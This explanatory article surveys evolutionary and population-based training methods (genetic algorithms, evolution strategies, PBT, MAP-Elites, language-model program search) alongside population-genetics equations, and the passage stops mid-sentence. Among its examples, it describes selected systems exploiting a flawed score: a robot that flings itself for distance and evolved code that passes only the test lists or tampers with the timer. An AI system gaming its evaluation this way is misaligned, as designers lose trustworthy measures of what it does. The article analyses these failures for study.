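# Evolutionary and Population-Based Training: How Reliably Selection Reaches the Designer's Target

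## What does it mean to train an AI system by selection?

Evolutionary training is a family of methods for building AI systems by repeated trial, scoring and copying. A program makes many variants of a system, runs and scores each one, discards those with low scores and makes slightly altered copies of the rest. It repeats this cycle, sometimes for thousands of rounds. The designer writes the selection rule, meaning the procedure that scores the variants and decides which ones stay, but does not write the final behaviour and may have no idea beforehand what it will look like.

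Evolution does not require living things. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018), a collection of first-hand stories from researchers who evolve programs and simulated creatures, gives the conditions for evolution as replication, variation and selection, in any medium. In a computer, replication means copying a data structure, and variation means changing some of its entries at random. An engineer then does what a horse breeder does, except that a formula, called the fitness function, picks the parents. Biologists who use digital evolution as a laboratory often write no such formula. Their digital organisms compete for processor time or memory, and those that copy themselves successfully become common. Fitness in that setting is reproductive success, as it is in nature, and no designer has set a target for the outcome.

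### Six robots, two rounds

In an invented example of this loop, a designer wants a simulated four-legged robot to walk. The score is how many metres the robot covers in ten seconds. A list of twelve numbers sets how far, how fast and in what order its joints swing.

The program starts with a population of six lists of random numbers, and each pass through the loop is a generation. The program copies the list, which is the robot's genotype, and scores the movement the list produces, which is the phenotype. In the first generation most of the robots just twitch, and the six cover 0.0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 0.9 and 1.1 metres. The rule keeps the best two and discards the other four. The program then makes two copies of each survivor and adds small random changes, called mutations, to a few numbers in each copy.

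In the second generation, the two parents cover 0.9 and 1.1 metres again, since this simulator has no noise. The copies of the 1.1-metre robot cover 0.3 and 1.4 metres, and the copies of the 0.9-metre robot cover 1.0 and 1.7. The average has risen from 0.45 metres to about 1.07 without anyone having to understand why. The new leader descends from the runner-up, so its line would have ended after one round if the designer had kept only the best robot. Keeping one robot out of six applies more selection pressure than keeping two, meaning that it favours high scorers over low scorers more strongly.

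A score landscape is a map on which every possible list is a point, similar lists are close together, and the height of the ground shows the score. Biologists use the same picture and call it an "adaptive landscape". Blount, Lenski and Losos (2018) explain in *Contingency and determinism in evolution* how the landscape's shape affects where selection leads. On smooth ground with one peak, selection eventually drives a population to the top. On rugged ground, the result depends more on where the population starts, and it may stop at a local optimum, a point from which every small change lowers the score although higher ground exists elsewhere. They concede that the picture is flawed because real genotypes have far too many dimensions for anyone to draw the possible routes.

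Most neural networks are trained by gradient descent rather than selection. The training program calculates how a tiny change in each parameter would affect the error, then shifts all the parameters at once in the direction that reduces it. This requires an error formula with usable slopes. Selection requires only a total score for each candidate, so it also works with scores that have no slope to follow, such as a count of games won. However, a total carries little information about which parts of a candidate helped or hurt. If a robot's hind legs move well but its front legs trip it, selection discards the good hind-leg settings with the rest. It also copies a winning robot's useless settings along with the useful ones.

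Many systems combine selection with gradient descent. In population-based training, which Jaderberg, Dalibard and colleagues introduced in *Population Based Training of Neural Networks* (2017), networks learn by gradient descent for a while, and then altered copies of the better ones replace the poor ones. The selection score can differ from the quantity that gradient descent optimizes, though Jaderberg and colleagues say the two should correlate. They present this freedom as an advantage because it lets a designer select directly on the measure people care about, such as BLEU, which rates a machine translation by its overlap with human translations. But BLEU is still only a proxy for the quality of the translation, which is what a reader wants.

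### Three ways to fall short

Suppose some list of numbers makes the robot crouch, fling itself forward, land on its back and slide. It covers 5 metres in ten seconds, while the best possible walk covers 4, so the rule keeps the flinging robot. This is a specification error, a difference between the score and the intended goal. Such cases are common enough that Lehman and colleagues made misspecified fitness functions one of the four categories for their 32 anecdotes, which they chose from 90 submissions.

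A search shortfall is the gap between the best possible score and the score the search reaches. Suppose the population settles on a shuffle that covers 2 metres, and every small change to the shuffle trips the robot. Each mutated copy scores worse than its parent, so selection removes it. The walk and the fling are both in the search space, but the population stays at a local optimum 3 metres short of the highest score.

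A transfer failure occurs when a system behaves well under the conditions in which it was scored but not under others. For example, a robot might walk 4 metres across a simulated floor, as the designer hoped, and then fall over on carpet. Biologists see something similar. Blount and colleagues report that populations which evolved separately under the same conditions, and reached similar fitness there, commonly differ more in how they perform in other environments. Similar performance in one environment can therefore come from quite different underlying mechanisms.

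It is useful to distinguish specification errors from transfer failures by what the robot does during the ten-second scored trial. If the designer would dislike that behavior, the score is at fault. If the trial looks fine and the trouble begins elsewhere, it is a transfer failure, and watching scored trials will not reveal it. There is some merit in calling a transfer failure a specification error too, because a designer who cared about carpet should have scored the robots on carpet.

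These failures also interact, and a search shortfall can hide a specification error. A population stuck at the shuffle never gets near the fling. The designer sees a robot moving on its feet, if slowly, concludes that the score is sound, and pays for a run a hundred times larger. That run finds the fling, which the flawed score had favoured from the first generation. Decent behaviour from a weak search is therefore poor evidence that the score is right, and a better search can make the robot worse while raising its score.

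A stronger search can also lead away from a loophole. If the best walk covered 6 metres and the fling was easy to find, a weak search would stop at the fling and a strong one might get past it to walking. The result depends on whether the loophole outscores the best intended behaviour and how hard each is to reach, and the designer usually knows neither. We can't tell from collections of anecdotes how often this happens, because they contain only the loopholes that some search was strong enough to find.

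### Contingency, path dependence and constraint

Even with a fixed score, the history of a run may affect where it ends. In 1989 the palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould asked whether life would turn out the same if someone rewound the tape and played it again, and he thought it would not. He called the reason contingency but, as Blount and colleagues point out, never formally defined it, and he often conflated two ordinary meanings of the word, chance and dependence. The philosopher John Beatty distinguished them in *Replaying Life's Tape* (2006). Contingency can mean unpredictability, where identical populations in identical environments can end up different, or causal dependence, where the outcome varies with the ancestor. Beatty contrasts causal dependence with a marble at the bottom of a bowl, which could have rolled there from anywhere inside the lip, so its final position doesn't show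 where it began.

Historical contingency means that the outcome depends on particular earlier events that could have gone differently. The mutation that took one robot to 1.7 metres may have been such an event. With a different random draw, the robots of the fiftieth generation might trot instead of hop.

Path dependence means that the state already reached affects which later states are likely or possible. Once all six robots hop, a mutation that would improve a trotting robot makes a hopper fall, so the rule discards it. Geneticists use the term epistasis when a mutation's effect depends on the other genes present. *Historical Contingency Causes Divergence in Adaptive Expression of the lac Operon*, a study of bacterial gene regulation, explains that if mutations affected fitness independently of one another, later changes would not meaningfully depend on earlier ones.

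Constraint is a limit on or bias in the variants that the process can produce. If a single number controls both of a robot's front legs, they always swing together, so the process never produces a trotting robot for the rule to score.

Contingency requires an event that could have gone differently and a process that preserves its effects. Chance alone has no lasting effect if the process is not path dependent, just as the marble can rattle about on the way down and still end at the bottom. Path dependence can also occur without chance. Hopping might be so easy to find that every run finds it first, in which case later generations depend on it even though nothing could have gone differently. A constraint operates whatever the history of the run, and shows up as a behaviour missing from every rerun. Repeatable results are therefore harder to interpret than they look, because if twenty runs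 all end in hopping, selection may have driven them there, or the encoding may have allowed little else.

Usage of these terms varies in writing about biology. Xie, Pu and colleagues (2021), in *Contingency and chance erase necessity in the experimental evolution of ancestral proteins*, treat "contingency" and "path-dependence" as synonyms and reserve "chance" for differences between runs from the same starting point. "Constraint" also has more than one meaning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Adaptationism* describes Ron Amundson's distinction between constraint on form, where an organism's development cannot produce the variant, and constraint on adaptation, where a population would have to leave a local peak to reach it. Only constraint on form is a constraint in the sense defined above, since constraint on adaptation is a local optimum. History can also create constraints.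 Beatty's example is the whale, whose four-legged ancestors gave selection different variations to act on than the legless ancestors of fish did, and which still has a vestigial pelvis.

Contingency comes in degrees, which Ereshefsky and Turner (2019) illustrate in *Historicity and explanation* with a calculation that follows the work of Eric Desjardins. If an outcome depends on two forks each going the required way, and each does so with probability 0.5, the outcome has probability 0.25. If the first fork's probability is 0.2 instead, the outcome's probability falls to 0.1. On Desjardins' account, a contingent outcome may even be highly probable, as long as a different past would have changed its probability.

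Ereshefsky and Turner also dispute Beatty's later view that history matters only in an indeterministic world. This dispute bears on training programs, which usually draw their "random" mutations from a deterministic generator, so the same seed (the number that starts the generator) can reproduce a run exactly. On Beatty's view, such a run would seem to have no contingency. Ereshefsky and Turner instead emphasize people's lack of information, which seems to fit training better because a designer can't tell in advance which seeds lead to hopping.

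### The same question in biology

Biologists were already arguing in the nineteenth century about how much of an organism can be explained by what selection favoured. The best-known attack on the view that selection explains nearly everything is Gould and Lewontin (1979), *The Spandrels of San Marco and the Panglossian Paradigm*. A spandrel is the tapering triangular space formed where a dome rests on rounded arches. In St Mark's in Venice, the arches created these spaces and the mosaicists used what was there, but the mosaics fit so well that a visitor might think the spaces were made for them. Gould and Lewontin accused their colleagues of a similar mistake when they divided an organism into traits, explained each trait as an optimum, and attributed any shortfall to trade-offs with other traits. Gould later said, in *The Pattern of Life's History*, that they were attacking only the idea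 that natural selection accounts for everything in the form of organisms, not natural selection itself.

Several of the alternatives in the 1979 paper also apply to the robots. A feature may be a by-product. If the same number drives the hips and a tail, selection for a good stride also produces a wagging tail that does nothing for the score. Luck also matters, because a new mutation with a selective advantage *s* has a probability of only about 2*s* of becoming established, or roughly 2 percent for a 1 percent advantage. The six robots avoid this problem because their scores are exact and the rule always keeps the best, but with noisy scores a good copy can be lost after one bad trial. Sometimes several solutions are equally good. The land snail *Cerion* has at least two developmental routes to a white shell, two to a thick one and three to a squat one, and all twelve combinations occur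 in the Bahamas. Gould and Lewontin saw no point in asking why one island's combination is optimal.

The paper's closest example of a specification error is a hypothetical case from Lewontin. A mutation that doubles the number of eggs will sweep through a population even if limited food means that the extra young all die and the population is no better adapted than before. The parallel is loose because nature has no intended goal, but the case shows that selection can work perfectly without producing anything an observer would call an improvement.

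"The Spandrels of San Marco and the Panglossian Paradigm" criticises biologists for accepting adaptive explanations without testing the alternatives. In one of its examples, a researcher placed a stuffed male near bluebird nests and found that the resident males were less aggressive on later visits, after the eggs had been laid. He attributed this to the males' greater certainty of paternity, but never tested whether they had simply learned to recognise the dummy. Anyone who assumes that each feature of an evolved network is there because it raised the score is making the same sort of inference.

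People who disagree about the power of selection are often arguing about different claims. *Three Kinds of Adaptationism* (Godfrey-Smith, 2001) separates three positions. Empirical adaptationism is the view that selection is powerful and ubiquitous, that few constraints limit the variation it works on, and that one can largely predict the outcome from selection alone. Explanatory adaptationism is the view that apparent design is the central question of biology and selection is the answer, which could be true even if selection were rare. Methodological adaptationism is advice to researchers to look for adaptation and good design first. None of these implies another, and Gould and Lewontin's paper challenges the empirical and methodological versions.

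How reliably selection reaches a designer's target is partly a question about empirical adaptationism, with a written score in place of natural fitness. Godfrey-Smith cautions that "the power of selection" means the power of variation and selection together, because a mutation's usefulness does not make it more likely to arise. For example, the 5 metres that a fling would score do not make the mutations needed for it more likely.

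He also discusses a test, proposed by Steven Orzack and Elliott Sober, that applies almost directly to training by selection. The test is to predict the outcome from selection alone, then from selection plus everything else, and see how much the extra information helps. For the robots, a designer can predict the fling from the score alone. If the run produces the shuffle instead, the designer has to look at the mutations, the encoding and the six starting lists to find out why. Getting the fling confirms empirical adaptationism for that run, but the designer still doesn't have a robot that walks.

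## How do the main procedures work?

The loop that bred the six robots was a genetic algorithm with truncation selection, which ranked the candidates by their own scores and kept only those above a fixed rank. Other procedures score something else, such as a group of similar networks or a network partway through its training. The choice of what to score matters as much as the scoring formula, because two procedures with the same formula can select different systems.

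### Genetic algorithms

Such, Madhavan and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Neuroevolution*, ran almost the same loop on neural networks with over four million parameters, which played Atari video games from the screen image. A candidate is the full list of a network's parameters, θ. The program starts with 1,000 random networks and has each one play a game. The 20 highest scorers become parents. To make a child, the program picks one of the 20 at random and adds a small random number to every parameter:

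θ′ = θ + σε

Here ε is a list of random draws from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and σ sets the size of the mutation (0.002 for the Atari games). The program makes 1,000 children this way, adds an unchanged copy of the best network (called elitism), and starts the next generation. Many genetic algorithms also use crossover, which mixes the parameters of two parents, but Such and colleagues left it out for simplicity.

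This procedure ranks candidates by their own scores and selects only on that rank. The 1st and the 20th network can each expect about 50 children, while the 21st gets none, even if it scored almost as well as the 20th. Atari games involve some luck, so a mediocre network can get into the top 20 through one good game. To reduce the effect of luck on the choice of the elite, Such and colleagues had the ten best networks play 30 more games each, but they chose the parents on a single game.

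Selection doesn't directly penalize a parent for being fragile. Suppose two networks score the same, but small mutations ruin the first and barely affect the second. Each gets about 50 children. The first network's line will probably die out a generation later, when its children score badly, unless elitism preserves the parent itself.

Such and colleagues store each network as only the random seed that created its first ancestor and the seeds of all the mutations since. Replaying the seeds in order rebuilds the network, so a record of its descent that takes up a few thousand bytes is enough to reproduce four million parameters.

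### Evolution strategies

"Evolution strategies" is an old name for a broad family of methods. In recent work on neural networks, ES usually means the simplified version that Salimans, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning*, tested on games and simulated robots. (Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and reward, usually with gradient descent.) ES keeps one network rather than a population of survivors. In each round the program makes many randomly perturbed copies, scores them, shifts the network toward the perturbations that scored well and throws all the copies away. The quantity it tries to maximise is

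J(θ) = E[R(θ + σε)]

where R is the score and E is the average over random draws of ε. J is therefore the average score of a cloud of networks centred on θ, which can differ a great deal from the score of θ itself.

To climb J the program needs its slope. R may not have a usable one, but averaging over the cloud smooths out its jumps. Write z for a perturbed network θ + σε, and π(z | θ) for the bell-curve density that gives the chance of drawing z when the centre is θ. Then

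J(θ) = ∫ R(z) π(z | θ) dz

Moving the centre changes how likely each z is, but not what it scores. So θ appears only in the density, and there is no need to differentiate R at all. Since the slope of any density equals the density times the slope of its logarithm,

∇J(θ) = ∫ R(z) π(z | θ) ∇log π(z | θ) dz = E[R(z) ∇log π(z | θ)]

For a bell curve, log π(z | θ) is −|z − θ|²/2σ² plus a constant. Its slope with respect to θ is (z − θ)/σ², which is the same as ε/σ. Substituting gives the estimator:

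∇J(θ) = (1/σ) E[R(θ + σε) ε]

The program draws *n* perturbations, multiplies each by the score it produced, averages the results and divides by σ. It then moves θ a small step in the resulting direction.

A one-parameter example shows how this affects the choice between two peaks. Let the score be 6 for any x between −2 and 2, 10 for any x between 7.9 and 8.1, and 0 everywhere else. The best individual candidate is at x = 8. But with σ = 0.5, only about 16 percent of a cloud centred on 8 falls on the narrow peak, so its average score is 1.6. Almost all of a cloud centred on 0 falls on the broad peak, so its average is 6.0. With σ = 0.05, 95 percent of the cloud at 8 falls on its peak, so it has the higher average, 9.5. The preference switches at a σ of about 0.12, so σ is part of the selection rule as well as a technical setting.

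If the centre is instead at x = 2, on the edge of the broad peak, with σ = 0.5, the perturbations ε = +1 and ε = −1 give copies at 2.5 and 1.5, which score 0 and 6. The estimated slope is (0 × 1 + 6 × −1)/(2 × 0.5) = −6. With a step size of 0.05, the centre moves to 1.7, a point the program has never scored. If the centre had started at x = 5, practically every copy would have scored 0 and the search would have stayed where it was, because a peak affects the search only if copies land on it, however high its J is.

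Lehman, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *ES Is More Than Just a Traditional Finite-Difference Approximator*, built several two-parameter landscapes to separate J from R. One of them, the Donut, is a peak with a hole of zero score in the middle. With σ = 0.16, ES puts its centre in the hole, because most of the cloud then falls on the high ground around the hole. A designer who deploys the centre, as is usual, gets the worst score in the neighbourhood. The search worked correctly and found a high value of J, but the designer wrote R and may not have noticed that the procedure was maximising J instead.

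A wide cloud can also help, though no value of σ suits every landscape. Lehman and colleagues found that on a slope dotted with small local peaks, ES with a large σ passed over them and reached the highest ground, while ES with a tiny σ got stuck on the first one. On a path that narrowed as it rose, the wide cloud stopped partway up, but ordinary gradient-following reached the end.

Lehman and colleagues then checked whether the effect survives in a larger problem, controlling a simulated humanoid with a network of about 167,000 parameters. They trained ten networks with each of three methods (ES, a genetic algorithm and TRPO, a gradient-based form of reinforcement learning) to roughly the same score, then added random noise to the parameters. The ES networks kept significantly more of their performance. The genetic algorithm's networks did worse even with noise about a ninth as large, the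 size of the mutations they had evolved under. This is good evidence that ES tends to find broad peaks in practice, but the test covered only noise in the parameters. It leaves open whether ES networks also cope better with other kinds of disturbance, as the robot on the carpet would need to.

In practice, the method differs a little from the formula. Salimans and colleagues test every perturbation together with its opposite, which makes the estimate less noisy, and replace raw scores with ranks. With ranks, an unusually high score of 1,000 counts no more than any other first-place score, so the update no longer follows J exactly. For some Atari games, random changes to a standard network mostly produced players that always took the same action, whatever was on the screen. This left selection with little variation to act on until they changed the network's design to make it more sensitive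 to the image.

ES is easy to run on many machines, because workers that share random seeds need to send each other only one number per trial. Salimans and colleagues used 1,440 workers to train a simulated humanoid to walk in under ten minutes. *Evolution Strategies at Scale* (Qiu, Gan and colleagues, 2025) applied much the same update to language models with billions of parameters, using only 30 perturbed copies per round.

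### Population-based training

PBT leaves the weights to gradient descent and uses selection mainly for the hyperparameters, the settings that gradient descent needs but doesn't learn. The learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, is the usual example. Many networks train in parallel, each with its own weights and hyperparameters, and Jaderberg and colleagues describe what happens to them as four operations:

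- *Step* updates a network's weights by gradient descent under its current hyperparameters.
- *Eval* measures the performance the designer wants to select on, such as the average reward over the last ten games.
- *Exploit* compares the network with others and, if it is doing badly, overwrites its weights and hyperparameters with those of a better one.
- *Explore* changes the copied hyperparameters at random.

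A network goes through exploit and explore only after it has trained for a minimum number of steps since its last change. The minimum was 2,000 steps in the translation experiments and between one and ten million steps of play in the games. The networks don't have to wait for one another.

Jaderberg and colleagues replaced the bottom 20 percent of networks and multiplied hyperparameters by 0.8 or 1.2. *Multiple-Frequencies Population-Based Training* (Doulazmi, Lehuger and colleagues, 2025) uses a 25 percent cut and factors of 0.8 or 1.25. The 25 percent cut suits an example with eight networks because it replaces exactly two. In this example, the networks score 71, 64, 58, 55, 52, 47, 31 and 22. The top two have learning rates of 0.0010 and 0.0004, and the bottom two have 0.0050 and 0.00005.

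The exploit step gives each of the bottom two networks the weights and learning rate of a randomly chosen winner. Suppose the network scoring 31 copies the one scoring 71, and the network scoring 22 copies the one scoring 64. The explore step then multiplies the first copied learning rate by 1.25, giving 0.00125, and the second by 0.8, giving 0.00032. The other six networks are unchanged. Copying alone has raised the average score from 50 to 60.25.

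Neither new learning rate has had any effect yet, since the copies have the same weights as their originals. The next comparison will be the first to test 0.00125 against 0.0010. The two discarded rates were not tested again. If the network at 22 had unlucky starting weights, a good learning rate may have been discarded with it.

Applied one after the other, the original factors of 1.2 and 0.8 leave a rate at 96 percent of its starting value, whereas 1.25 and 0.8 return it to where it began. Over many changes, the original factors therefore gradually lower the rate in a typical lineage even without selection, which is a small example of bias in the variants.

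PBT yields a schedule of settings because the copies inherit weights and continue training from there. The final winner's weights, including those it inherited, may have trained at a learning rate of 0.0010, then 0.00125, then 0.0010 again and then 0.0008, so the last value alone isn't enough to reproduce the network. Jaderberg and colleagues tested whether the schedule matters by training agents in DeepMind Lab, a set of 3D game levels, with the final hyperparameters fixed from the start. These agents did worse than those trained with full PBT. In their translation runs, the learning rate jumped by three orders of magnitude early on and then decayed, much like the schedule experts had designed by hand. Dropout, the rate at which training switches off random parts of the network, rose almost tenfold, fell back and then slowly climbed again.

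Their toy problem shows why a changing setting can beat any fixed one. Two workers start at *a* = *b* = 0.9 and try to maximise 1.2 − (*a*² + *b*²), but one worker's training formula includes only *a* and the other's includes only *b*. Alone, each worker brings one number to zero and scores about 0.4. When the weaker worker copies the stronger every four steps and then slightly changes its own training formula, the search reaches the optimum, with most of the gain coming from the copying.

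PBT also favours short-term score because it selects during training. Suppose one learning rate gives a network a score of 60 now and 65 eventually, while another gives 50 now and would give 90 after three more rounds. If the cut falls between 50 and 60, PBT discards the second setting, even though it is better in the long run. The current score reflects all the training a lineage has had, but not what the network would learn next. Lengthening the interval between cuts gives slow starters more time, but the settings then adapt less often. Doulazmi and colleagues found that, over long enough runs, this preference can make PBT perform worse than plain random search.

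The original experiments made a strong case for the method when they appeared in 2017. These are the gains that Jaderberg and colleagues reported:

| Task | Measure | Baseline | With PBT |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind Lab, 15 levels | Percent of human score | 93 | 106 |
| Atari, 4 games | Percent of human score | 147 | 181 |
| StarCraft II, 6 mini-games | Percent of human score | 36 | 39 |
| English-to-German translation | BLEU on the test set | 22.30 | 22.65 |
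| Image generation | Inception score | 6.45 | 6.89 |

The baseline for the games was random search over hyperparameters with the same number of networks. For translation, it was a heavily tuned schedule, so a gain of even a third of a BLEU point means that PBT matched a lot of expert tuning. The Atari average comes from only four games and a population of 80. With a population of 10, PBT scored below the baseline on two of the four. Jaderberg and colleagues attribute this to greedy selection, which makes a small population lose its variety and get stuck in a local optimum.

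In the image experiment, the program selected networks by their Inception score, which rates generated pictures by running them through an image classifier. The researchers computed the reported scores with a different classifier, because selecting directly on the reported number might have inflated it.

### MAP-Elites

All the procedures described so far push the population toward a single winner. In Jaderberg and colleagues' Atari and image-generation runs, every final network descended from the same initial one. Quality-diversity search instead keeps the best candidate of each behavioural kind. *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites* (Mouret and Clune, 2015) gives a full description of MAP-Elites, a simple way to do this.

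The designer chooses a score and a few features, such as a robot's height and weight, and divides each feature's range into intervals. The intervals form a grid, and each cell holds at most one candidate. The program fills some cells with random candidates, then repeats a short cycle. It picks an occupied cell at random, makes a mutated copy of the candidate there, and measures the copy's score and features. The copy goes into the cell that matches its features if that cell is empty or if the copy scores higher than the candidate already there.

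A candidate competes only with the occupant of its own cell, and a high score doesn't give it more offspring. A slow, heavy robot can remain a parent until a faster robot of the same build turns up. Its descendants may land in other cells, so a poor design can lead to a good one elsewhere on the grid. Mouret and Clune say the method often finds a better overall solution than searches that look only for the best one, though they call their data preliminary.

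For the four-legged robot, the feature could be the fraction of the trial in which its feet touch the ground. The shuffle keeps its feet down nearly all the time and the fling hardly at all, so they belong in different cells. The fling travels 5 metres but no longer eliminates a 2-metre shuffle or a 4-metre walk, so the designer can look over the grid and choose the walk. This works only because the feature happens to distinguish these behaviours. If the grid used height and weight instead, the fling and the walk would fall in the same cell, and the fling would replace the walk because it travels farther.

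Mouret and Clune write that a cell may be empty either because no candidate with those features can exist or because one can and the search didn't find it. In the terms used for the robots, the first reason is a constraint and the second is a search shortfall, and the grid doesn't show which one applies.

### Program search with language models

In the newest of these procedures, each candidate is a piece of computer code, and a language model writes the mutations. *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (2026) cites two prominent systems of this type, FunSearch (Romera-Paredes et al., *Nature*, January 2024) and AlphaEvolve (Novikov et al., June 2025).

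The user of AlphaEvolve supplies a plain-language description of the problem, a starting program and an evaluator that scores programs. The starting program is typically naive and unoptimised, according to *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026). *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) describes the cycle that follows. The system draws earlier programs from a database, puts them into a prompt and asks a language model for changes. It then compiles the new code, runs the evaluator on it, ranks the results and returns only correct, high-ranking programs to the database. To keep some variety in the database, it can use a MAP-Elites grid or divide the programs into "islands", groups that evolve largely apart.

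Suppose the user wants a faster way to sort lists. The starting program uses a slow textbook method. The evaluator runs each candidate on 100 lists, rejects it if any come out in the wrong order, and otherwise scores its speed. The language model might change a loop or replace the whole method. A program that sorts those 100 lists quickly and correctly but fails on other lists would get a high score, and so would one that made the timer report too short a time.

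*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) describes the language model as the source of variation and the evaluator as the fitness function. Selection therefore works as it does in other evolutionary methods, but the mutations are different. Random noise is as likely to hurt one parameter as another, whereas a language model is given the problem description and can propose changes that suit it. Godfrey-Smith's caution that a mutation's usefulness doesn't make it more likely to arise applies much less here.

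The evaluator still has to capture what the user wants, and *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* reports that expert users spent many months finding the unstated constraints and the scoring that would steer AlphaEvolve to valid solutions. The cycle is easier to copy. *CodeEvolve* (2025), an open-source version with islands, matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine benchmark problems.

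The table sets the five procedures side by side in their basic forms.

| Procedure | What varies | What the score measures | Over what horizon | What the next round inherits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genetic algorithm with truncation | Every parameter, through random noise | The candidate's own performance | One trial or a few | Parameters of the top-ranked candidates |
| Evolution strategies | Random perturbations around one network | Each copy's performance, which the update averages over the cloud | One trial per copy | The shifted centre only |
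| Population-based training | Hyperparameters at random, weights by gradient descent | Current performance of a partly trained network | Training so far, with a new comparison at each interval | Weights and hyperparameters, with random changes to the copied hyperparameters |
| MAP-Elites | The candidate's description, through mutation or crossover | Performance relative to the occupant of the same cell | One evaluation | The best candidate so far in every cell |
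| Language-model program search | Program code, through a language model's edits | The program's result in the evaluator | One run of the evaluator | Code of high-ranking correct programs |

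## Which improvements can selection reach, and how fast?

Population genetics has equations for how far one round of selection moves a population, and computer science has estimates of how many rounds a search needs. Both quantities depend heavily on which variants arise for selection to act on.

### One round of selection

In 1970 George Price published an equation that splits the change in a population's average into two parts:

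Δz̄ = Cov(w, z)/w̄ + E(w Δz)/w̄

Here z is any trait of a parent, and z̄ is its average over the population. The parent contributes w descendants to the next round, counting itself if it survives, and w̄ is the average of w. Δz is the descendants' average trait minus the parent's own. The first term, a covariance, is positive when parents with a high z leave more descendants. The second term measures how far copying and mutation shift the trait.

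We can check this with the six robots. Each of the two survivors contributed three robots to the second generation, itself and two copies, and the other four contributed none, so w̄ is 1. The survivors averaged 1.0 metre and all six averaged 0.45, so the first term is 0.55. Mutation raised the average of the 0.9-metre robot's line by 0.3 and lowered the average of the other line by 0.17, so the second term is about 0.07. The two terms add up to 0.62, which raises the average from 0.45 to 1.07 metres, as before.

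The second term was favorable in that example by luck. Most random changes to a working system are harmful, so the term is usually negative. A population stops improving when the damage from mutation cancels the gain from selection.

Price's equation is an identity, so it holds for any trait under any selection rule, but it can't forecast anything because filling it in requires measurements of the next generation. The trait z can be something other than the score. If z is how much a robot wags its tail, the first term is positive whenever robots that wag more leave more copies, whatever the reason.

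The breeder's equation does make a forecast, at the price of some assumptions, chiefly that offspring resemble their parents in a simple linear way:

R = h²S

S is the selection differential, the gap between the average of the chosen parents and the average of the whole population. R is the response, the change in the average from one generation to the next. The heritability h² is the share of the variation in the trait that comes from genetic differences of the kind that parents pass on. Suppose a flock of chickens averages 2,000 grams and the breeder picks parents averaging 2,300. With a heritability of 0.4, the next generation should average 2,120 grams. The remaining 180 grams of the parents' advantage came from good feed, luck and gene combinations that sexual reproduction breaks up. (A noisy score lowers the response in the same way, because part of the winners' margin was luck.)

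### Traits that move together

Russell Lande extended the breeder's equation to several traits at once in 1979:

Δz̄ = Gβ

Δz̄ now lists the change in each trait. The selection gradient, β, lists how strongly selection favours an increase in each trait when the others stay fixed. G is a table whose diagonal entries give the heritable variance of each trait. Its other entries give the genetic covariances, which measure how far the genes that raise one trait also raise another.

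Take two traits with

G = [[1, 0.8], [0.8, 1]]

Each has a variance of 1, and they share most of their genetic variation. Multiplying G by four different selection gradients gives these responses:

| What the breeder selects for | β | Change in trait 1 | Change in trait 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| More of trait 1, trait 2 ignored | (1, 0) | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| More of both | (1, 1) | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| More of trait 1, less of trait 2 | (1, −1) | 0.2 | −0.2 |
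| More of trait 1, trait 2 held still | (1, −0.8) | 0.36 | 0 |

In the first row, selection ignores the second trait but still moves it by 0.8. In the third, the breeder selects for an increase in one trait and a decrease in the other, and each changes by only 0.2, one ninth of the response when the same effort goes into raising both. The population has plenty of variation, but very little of it lies in the direction the breeder wants. The last row shows that a designer can improve one trait without changing the other, but makes 64 percent less progress on it.

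If the 0.8 were exactly 1, the third row would be zero and selection could not separate the traits, however strong it was. This is the case for the robot whose two front legs share a single number.

Animal breeding has tested selection on a large scale. Broilers, chickens bred for meat, grew 10 grams a day in 1960 and 45 in 1996, according to *Undesirable side effects of selection for high production efficiency in farm animals* (Rauw, Kanis and colleagues, 1998), a review of more than 100 studies. Genetic selection accounts for 85 to 90 percent of the increase in body weight. Other traits changed along with growth. In one comparison, 9.7 percent of a 1991 commercial strain died by 42 days of age, against 2.2 percent of a randomly mated line dating from 1957. A leg-bone disorder affected 47.5 percent of the commercial birds and 1.2 percent of the randomly mated birds.

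The two lines in that comparison came from different original populations, so selection may not explain the whole difference. Experiments that select for high and for low weight within a species are more convincing. In one, 17.1 percent of the eggs from the heavy line were defective, compared with 2.4 percent from the light line.

Some of the extra growth came from appetite. Experimenters could force-feed day-old chicks from a light line 150 percent more than the chicks ate by choice. They couldn't overfeed chicks from the heavy line, which were already eating as much as their guts could hold. Rauw and colleagues report a suggestion that selection had damaged the brain's mechanism for feeling full. Selection on weight favors any heritable trait in the flock that increases weight.

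Male turkeys became so heavy that they injured the hens' backs when mating. In a wild population, this would have stopped the trend. Breeders switched to artificial insemination, which let them keep selecting for weight.

For the effect of selection on a second trait, Rauw and colleagues give the formula

CR = i h₁ h₂ r σ₂

where i is the intensity of selection, h₁ and h₂ are the square roots of the two heritabilities, r is the genetic correlation between the traits and σ₂ is the standard deviation of the second trait. Suppose the breeder keeps the top fifth of the animals (i = 1.4), the heritabilities are 0.4 and 0.1, and the correlation is −0.5. The second trait then falls by 0.14 standard deviations per generation. A farmer would hardly notice that in a year or two, but after 15 generations at the same rate it amounts to two standard deviations.

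Such forecasts hold for a few generations at most, because estimates of genetic correlations have large sampling errors and the correlations change as selection makes some genes more common. Rauw and colleagues call selection without knowledge of the underlying physiology "essentially a black box technique" and recommend selecting on more than production, which means moving from the first row of the table towards the last. More than twenty years later, van Marle-Köster and Visser (2021), in *Unintended consequences of selection for increased production on the health and welfare*, still found that health and welfare often suffer, most visibly on intensive farms.

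The birds reached the weights that breeders selected for, so none of this is a search shortfall. If the breeders also wanted healthy legs, it is a specification error. Under Lande's equation, the traits that a score leaves out will change too.

### How long does the climb take?

The equations describe one step. To work out how many steps selection needs, computer scientists study the (1+1) evolutionary algorithm, which is simple enough to analyse exactly. It keeps a single candidate, a string of n bits. In each round it makes one child by flipping each of the parent's bits independently with probability 1/n, and the child replaces the parent if its score is no worse.

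On the smoothest landscape, the score is the number of bits that are 1, so every correct flip helps regardless of the others. Hwang and Witt (2019), in *Sharp Bounds on the Runtime of the (1+1) EA via Drift Analysis*, give the expected number of evaluations as approximately

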